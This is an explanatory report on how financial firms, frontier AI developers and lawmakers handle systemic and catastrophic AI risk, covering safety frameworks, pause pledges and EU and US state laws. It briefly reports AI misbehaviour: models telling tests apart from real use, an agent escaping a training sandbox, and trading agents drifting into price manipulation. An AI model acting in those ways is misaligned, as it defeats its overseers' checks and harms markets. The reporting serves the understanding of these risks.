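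Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships reported in the 2026 survey of about 100 British financial firms, according to 凤凰网. Firms may still use more than three AI models, because many models can run in one company's data centres. But an outage at one of those companies could stop several models at once, so a bank with two AI suppliers may still have a single point of failure.

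European Central Bank research from November 2026 found that firms can share a risk even if they use AI for different purposes, such as credit scoring at a bank and portfolio management at an investment firm (reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). A careful supplier can also cause disruption. The trade body UK Finance, summarising the Bank of England's analysis, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once, just as a successful attack could. The supplier would be managing its own risk well, and so would each firm that had chosen it for its caution.

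Much of the authorities' advice is for individual firms to do more. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), called on financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026). The FSB had already published a draft of 12 non-binding practices, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the draft covers supply-chain concentration as part of managing third-party risk. A bank can follow this advice by counting how many of its own services depend on one supplier, but it cannot tell how many other banks also rely on that supplier.

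Supervisors are best placed to see the combined risk, because they can add up every firm's dependencies if firms report them. Britain also has a regime for supervising suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but supervisors cannot use its powers over a supplier until the Treasury designates it. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any and was gathering evidence. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) again stressed the importance of bringing the regime into operation.

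### AI agents that react to one another

Firms can also fail together because their systems behave alike. Suppose 20 funds hold the same bond, and each fund's AI agent sells once the price has fallen by a set limit. Each sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. If every agent has a limit of 2%, which may be prudent for any one fund, bad news that lowers the price by 2% makes all 20 sell, and the price ends up 12% down. If the limits instead run from 1% to 20% in steps of one point, the same news leads two agents to sell, their sales trigger a third, and the fall stops at 3.5%.

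The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* described this danger in April 2025, warning that more advanced trading systems could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Agents may also cause trouble by adapting to one another. In a Wharton School simulation reported by 凤凰网, AI trading programs could gradually come to manipulate prices by responding to each other's trades, without communicating, so a compliance team looking for a secret agreement would find none.

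The evidence so far comes mostly from models and simulations. Breeden writes that the Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on simulations to study when trading agents would herd, and that this work could explore how to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the consortium, a forum of public and private bodies, also discussed the risk that agents could act too quickly for people to intervene through the usual emergency controls, such as kill switches.

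In the British survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. Herding by AI agents is therefore mainly a future danger, but firms already depend on a few suppliers.

Firms may not keep such tight limits on their agents. According to the Bank of England record, adoption could accelerate sharply as the technology improves and firms revise their view of its costs and benefits. The record adds that firms deciding whether to deploy agents may overlook some costs to others, such as more payments fraud or markets more prone to sharp movements. Greater reliability would give each firm less reason for caution, but it would not necessarily make 20 similar agents safer together. In November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents that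 showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

### Could smaller harms lead to an existential catastrophe?

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a single disaster. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, for example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips kills people because they might switch it off, and turns the world's resources into paperclips. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk decisive. An accumulative existential risk instead builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

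Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI system could have ended civilisation by itself. Manipulation has degraded public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and household devices have become entry points for attackers. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

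An ordinary bank could do very little about the paperclip machine, but it could contribute to the decline in the 2040 scenario by handling data carelessly, having lax fraud controls or relying on the same supplier as everyone else. If Kasirzadeh is right, the work that companies already do on privacy, security and bias also reduces existential risk, so they don't entirely have to choose between addressing present harms and remote ones.

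The strength of this argument depends on whether a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere quickly, but not that societies could not recover, since they largely did. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one, but does not estimate the probability of either.

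Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity reflects reality and is a reason for better monitoring, but acknowledges that researchers still need to work out which signals would show that a system is close to breaking point. Without such signals, a risk manager cannot tell whether one more data leak matters to civilisation, and almost any corporate failing could count as a contribution to existential risk.

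For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development, similar to the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. These bodies would do the monitoring instead of individual companies, but they would need the companies' data.

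This would make fairly modest demands on the bank, which would not need its own theory of superintelligence. It would report failures and near misses even when they cost it little, disclose which suppliers its important services depend on, and keep enough trained staff to serve customers if the model stopped working. The bank already has a reason to keep a backup for its own outages. But reports of failures and near misses would mostly benefit others, so managing its own risks gives it little reason to pay for them.

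## Why do some AI developers plan for catastrophe before the law requires it?

The bank that bought its chatbot could leave misuse by strangers to the developer that trained the model, and some developers have accepted that responsibility. They publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some governments now make parts of these frameworks compulsory, but the first developers published theirs before any law required it.

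The theory that firms neglect harm they will never pay for does not predict that some AI developers would plan for catastrophe before the law requires it. Either these companies have goals besides profit, or their promises cost them less or earn them more than it seems.

### How a framework works

In a framework, a company promises that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company will put specified safeguards in place before going further. The company first chooses risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and then sets a capability threshold for each. For biological weapons, the threshold might be that the model gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known weapon.

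Staff then test the model against the threshold. They may give it expert exam questions, hire specialists to try to extract dangerous advice, or run a trial with novices. Suppose 10 of 100 novices produce a workable plan without the model, and 30 of another 100 do so with it. The developer has to decide whether a threefold rise counts as substantial help. It also needs a safety margin, because users may later find better prompts and tools than the testers had. Some developers therefore act at a lower warning level.

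A model that crosses the threshold needs two kinds of safeguards. Filters, account checks and monitoring make the model harder to misuse. Security measures protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters. A framework may also require the company to delay the release or, in the strictest version, halt training if the safeguards are not ready.

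This method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which is where the bank's risk register failed. Staff need to find out only what the model can do and whether the safeguards work. But the method depends on its tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The companies acted without proof that the models were dangerous, but they still released them, so these cases don't show that developers would give up a product.

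### Three developers' versions

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares the main versions from 2025 and 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
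| Thresholds | Capability levels, with separate plans for Anthropic and recommendations for the industry | "High" widens existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" opens new ones | "Critical capability levels", with earlier warning levels |
| Response | Risk reports, a safety roadmap, outside review | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Review of the safety case before release, and sometimes before large-scale internal use |
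| Stopping | No general promise to pause alone | Halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Hold back release until the review is satisfactory |
| If rivals are less careful | Commitments depend partly on competitors | May loosen its requirements if it says so publicly | May not follow the framework if others adopt nothing similar |

All three companies' frameworks allow them to do less if their rivals do less, so none sets a fixed minimum. This is what one would expect from the race argument.

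The companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic made three further revisions between February and the end of May 2026, according to its list of versions. In August, OpenAI began rewriting its own document after preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company found that, with the right tools, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

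A company that rewrites its rules as a model nears the strictest threshold may be learning from experience, or it may be loosening the rules so it can release the model. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, which supports the first explanation. Its staffing is harder to judge, because OpenAI disputes a *Financial Times* report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

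### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy had the clearest stopping condition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with a more flexible system. Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

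Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gives a blunter reason. One executive had told *TIME* that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast. Odysseus has his crew tie him there because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens. A pledge to pause has the same purpose, since a company needs it most when competition makes pausing expensive.

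There is still a serious argument for dropping it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that the chance of things going well is about 80% if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Under that assumption, stopping alone would let a more dangerous company take the lead and lower the chance of a good outcome by about 20 percentage points.

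The result changes if stopping could persuade others to slow down. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and that Anthropic's pause would bring one about with probability q. Pausing is then better if

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80,

which requires q to be above about 57%. The case against pausing therefore rests on two beliefs: that rivals would not follow, and that they are considerably less safe. Any developer can hold the second belief about the others. If they all do, each has a reason to keep going, and at least some of them must be wrong.

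Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some also decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth much, which is too sweeping, because Anthropic still tests its models and publishes risk reports. But if a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, outsiders should give the promise about as much weight as a forecast of the company's behaviour.

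### How far developers keep their promises

Other voluntary promises have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little above half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures. The low security score may therefore overstate the neglect, but it still gives outsiders no grounds for confidence that the weights are secure.

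*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information cannot solve this problem, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. It proposes independent audits with four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

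Until such audits exist, outsiders depend largely on companies' accounts of themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. But he argues that it can also move other companies towards safer practices, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Such influence is plausible, but it is disputed whether it outweighs the acceleration, and Amodei relies on Anthropic's own record to argue that it does.

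### Six weeks in November

The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

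As a second restraint, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. The company has also paused some model launches and is letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

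Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on when dangerous AI arrives looks far smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models it in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, a delay of about 6% of the six weeks, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

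The 14-day wait has more effect in the model than the concession that sounds larger, because it applies to every new generation. If Anthropic kept to the wait as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result is not independent confirmation.

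Repeated 14-day waits slow AI development by less than their combined length. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add up to an 84-day delay if all research stopped during each one, but much of the work continues because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

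Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time would be enough. Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is too short. Days or weeks would be only a small start by either standard.

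But postponement is only one benefit. A hundred people working on alignment for six weeks do over 11 years of one person's work, and better security could stop a theft that no delay would prevent. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say what the time has achieved. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

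How much the delay would hurt the company is just as uncertain. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news. But if investors had expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay, the shares would more likely have fallen.

### A limit that binds everyone

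OpenAI had also slowed down. In September, one of its AI agents broke out of a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Unlike Anthropic's delay, the pause followed an accident at the company itself.

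On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal resembles a frontier safety framework for the whole industry, under which developers would no longer fear losing to a less careful rival.

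The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

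A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and does not depend on a choice of exam questions.

A limit on perplexity could still miss much of the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that AI capabilities increasingly improve through techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks. These techniques might make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so the company could stay within the limit.

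Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without checks and penalties, each developer would have to guess whether the others were keeping to the limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that getting all the frontier developers to agree will be difficult. Even willing companies may face legal obstacles, as Amodei acknowledges, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

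### Beliefs, staff and reputation

The simplest explanation is that some founders believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Amodei says his concern predates Anthropic, and he worked on research into AI risks as early as 2016. He is unlikely to have expected that work to help sell a product that nobody had built yet. But believing early in the danger does not guarantee restraint later, because it can also persuade a founder that the technology is safest in his own hands and that he should develop it faster.

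Employees have some power too, because the best researchers are scarce and can leave. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories say each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their request therefore puts more pressure on employers to support common rules than on any one employer to stop.

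Amodei says he uses recruitment to influence other companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and reports similar effects with customers and the media.

Some evidence suggests that developers copy each other's safety promises. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations, including METR, a group that evaluates AI models. But Amodei mentions a White House accord that encouraged similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. If developers do copy a leader's promises, they may also copy its decision to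 abandon one.

A reputation for safety can help a developer win customers. A bank that cannot inspect a model's training, for example, may prefer a supplier that seems careful. This gives companies a commercial reason to protect the public, but only in ways that customers can see. A published safety framework or an announced delay earns more trust than an unannounced improvement in internal monitoring, even if the improvement prevents more harm.

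### Forestalling rules or writing them

Voluntary promises can also serve a political purpose. A company may hope that lawmakers will leave it alone if they see it regulating itself, or it may want a law if that law would suit it better than its competitors. GovAI notes that developers' frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. A company that writes the first version of a practice has a good chance of already complying when the practice becomes law.

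If new rules on testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million would pay 10%. The large company could still gain overall if the rules kept a small rival out of the market. An exemption for small developers would remove most of this advantage, so whether a company supports such exemptions is a clue to its motives.

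Rules about speed can protect a leader in another way. If one developer is three months ahead and every company must wait 60 days before using each new model for research, the leader may stay about three months ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

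A wish for favourable rules cannot fully explain this planning. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed its September call to slow down. Anthropic's own 14-day wait also binds nobody else, so it can only shorten the company's lead, a real but modest sacrifice of two weeks out of a few months.

These motives would lead companies to behave differently in some circumstances:

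| Motive | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' beliefs | Costly precautions that the public never hears about | Caution that fades when attention moves elsewhere |
| Staff pressure | More caution where researchers are hardest to replace | No response when safety staff resign |
| Reputation | Visible steps, timed for customers or investors | Spending on safeguards that stay secret |
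| Forestalling regulation | New promises when a law seems likely, and lobbying against the law | Support for strict, binding rules |
| Burdening rivals | Support for rules with high fixed costs or rules that preserve a lead | Exemptions for small firms, and restraint without waiting for others |

Of the possible explanations, a wish to forestall regulation fits Anthropic's conduct least well. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and someone trying to avoid rules would be unlikely to ask for that. The company's February decision to drop a pledge is weak evidence of its motives, because a company concerned only with its image might drop a pledge that had become expensive, but so might a founder who sincerely believed that rivals were more dangerous.

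The timing of the November delay does not show why Anthropic chose it either. The company announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when a reputation for responsibility was especially useful. But it had to decide around then anyway, because pretraining was due to start in November.

The most telling evidence of why a company plans for catastrophe is what it does when only insiders can see. Embedded evaluators could gather this evidence over time by recording whether managers fix weaknesses that nobody outside the company knows about, and whether they still do so when it would delay a release.

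## What do laws on systemic and catastrophic AI risk require, and of whom?

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was voluntary. Laws in the European Union and three US states now make parts of the developers' frameworks compulsory. These laws require developers of the most powerful models to assess certain severe risks to the public, document how they manage them, and report serious incidents.

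Almost every other company falls outside these duties, including banks, hospitals and retailers that only use a model. Lumenova predicted that most firms would focus on their own AI risks unless rules required more.

### Which models the EU covers

Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic if it is tied to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

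This definition is hard for regulators to apply to a model that nobody has used yet, so the law relies on the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as amended to July 2026, a model is presumed to be covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that level, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists some of the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's size and the quality or size of its training data.

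A common rule of thumb shows roughly where the line falls:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU presumption covers it. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10²³, as one criterion for classing a model as general-purpose at all, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

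Few companies train models on the scale that the presumption covers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties only in exceptional cases.

### What those developers must do

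According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission and comply with Article 55 of the Act.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of the additional duties. The provider must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack.

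The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides much of the detail missing from Article 55 on how much testing is enough and which risks to look for. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its Article 55 duties.

A signatory first writes a framework much like the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. It then identifies the systemic risks from each model, and it must always include four:

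- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The signatory also has to look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, threats to economic security and concentration of power. None of the 100 largest companies in Saeri's study publicly acknowledged the risk of power centralization, but a developer that signs the Code has to consider whether its models contribute to it.

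For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the risk. It then compares the estimate with the acceptance criteria in its own framework. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process, and it must complete the full process before putting the model on the market. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, which makes managers think about a danger before it appears in a test.

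The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the framework without redactions. It normally also receives a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, and updates on each company's most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed. The public may see less, because companies have to publish summaries only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

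Bengio and colleagues noted that no established mechanism existed to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The Code partly fills this gap because an outside body now sees the developer's reasoning, but the developer still chooses its own acceptance criteria and does not have to wait for approval.

The Code also partly addresses the problem of many firms depending on one model. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes the number of businesses and people that use a model, and the model's interactions with other AI systems. But a systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, so an ordinary outage at a popular supplier would probably not qualify, even if it affected many banks.

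### Who answers for the risk inside the company

When one of Rakova's interviewees brought up unfair algorithms, colleagues asked whose job that was. Measure 8.1 of the Code requires developers to decide whose job systemic risk is, by assigning four responsibilities. The last column of the table shows the arrangement the Code presumes is enough for a large company.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
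|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Carrying out risk assessments and checking the owners' work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
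| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help where appropriate |

Suppose the head of products wants to release a model in March, although tests of whether it could help with biological weapons were inconclusive. Because she is responsible for the risk, she can't leave it to a safety team with no say over the launch. The chief risk officer, who has no launch date to meet, can assess the risk himself and challenge her assessment. The auditors check whether both followed the company's process, and the board committee can question all of them. The Code doesn't give the risk officer a veto, so his influence still depends on whether the board listens.

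Under the Code, boards and senior managers must ensure that the people in these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. One indicator of this in the Code is that the company doesn't retaliate against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

This requires a good deal from developers, since none of the 12 frameworks in the 2025 study described a central risk function. Developers may also find it hard to tell exactly what Measure 8.1 requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on that measure because "the need for clarification is greatest" there, and offers a detailed checklist.

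### California's list of catastrophes

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting both the original training and later refinement. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need nearly three times as much computation to exceed it.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Legislators explain this choice in the opening findings of the text on AGORA, saying they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

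An incident that passes the law's threshold, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage, counts as a catastrophe only if it involves a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
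- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The law also doesn't cover the risk from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere.

Unlike the EU Code, this list leaves out manipulation. It also excludes most harm that builds up through many small events, such as sixty deaths in sixty unrelated incidents. If twenty banks' chatbots gave customers the same false answer about deposits and set off a run that cost billions, the event would fit none of the three descriptions.

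A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its handling of risks from internal use of its models. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months.

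The law allows a company to weaken its framework. A developer that dropped a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. But breaking the pledge while it was still in the framework would violate the law. A materially false or misleading claim to be following it would also be a violation, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

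SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and take serious concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002%. Several violations would cost more, and the publicity might hurt, but the fine itself would matter little to such a company. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

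### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment introduced the same $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

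The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's computation threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years, and share the office's costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The final law does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

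Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start in 2028. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028 in the Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

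The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check only whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer could therefore pass easily with a modest framework but fail with an ambitious one, which gives companies some reason to promise less.

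The state laws and the EU Code also differ in how quickly developers must report an incident:

| Rules | Normal deadline | Imminent danger of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No separate deadline |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours |
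| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours |

The definitions of an incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death, injury or harm large enough to be a catastrophe. The states also count a model deceiving its developer outside a test to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody, the state laws might not require its developer to report anything. The EU Code would require the developer to report a serious breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

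### Federal law after the midterms

The United States has no federal law that imposes similar duties, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national framework. This is plausible, because a frontier developer is unlikely to stay out of these states and would gain little by writing a different framework for each.

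That framework is not secure, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state regulation of AI. The order does not itself override state law, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes, so any challenge would need further action by agencies or courts.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They take control in January 2027, but a new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

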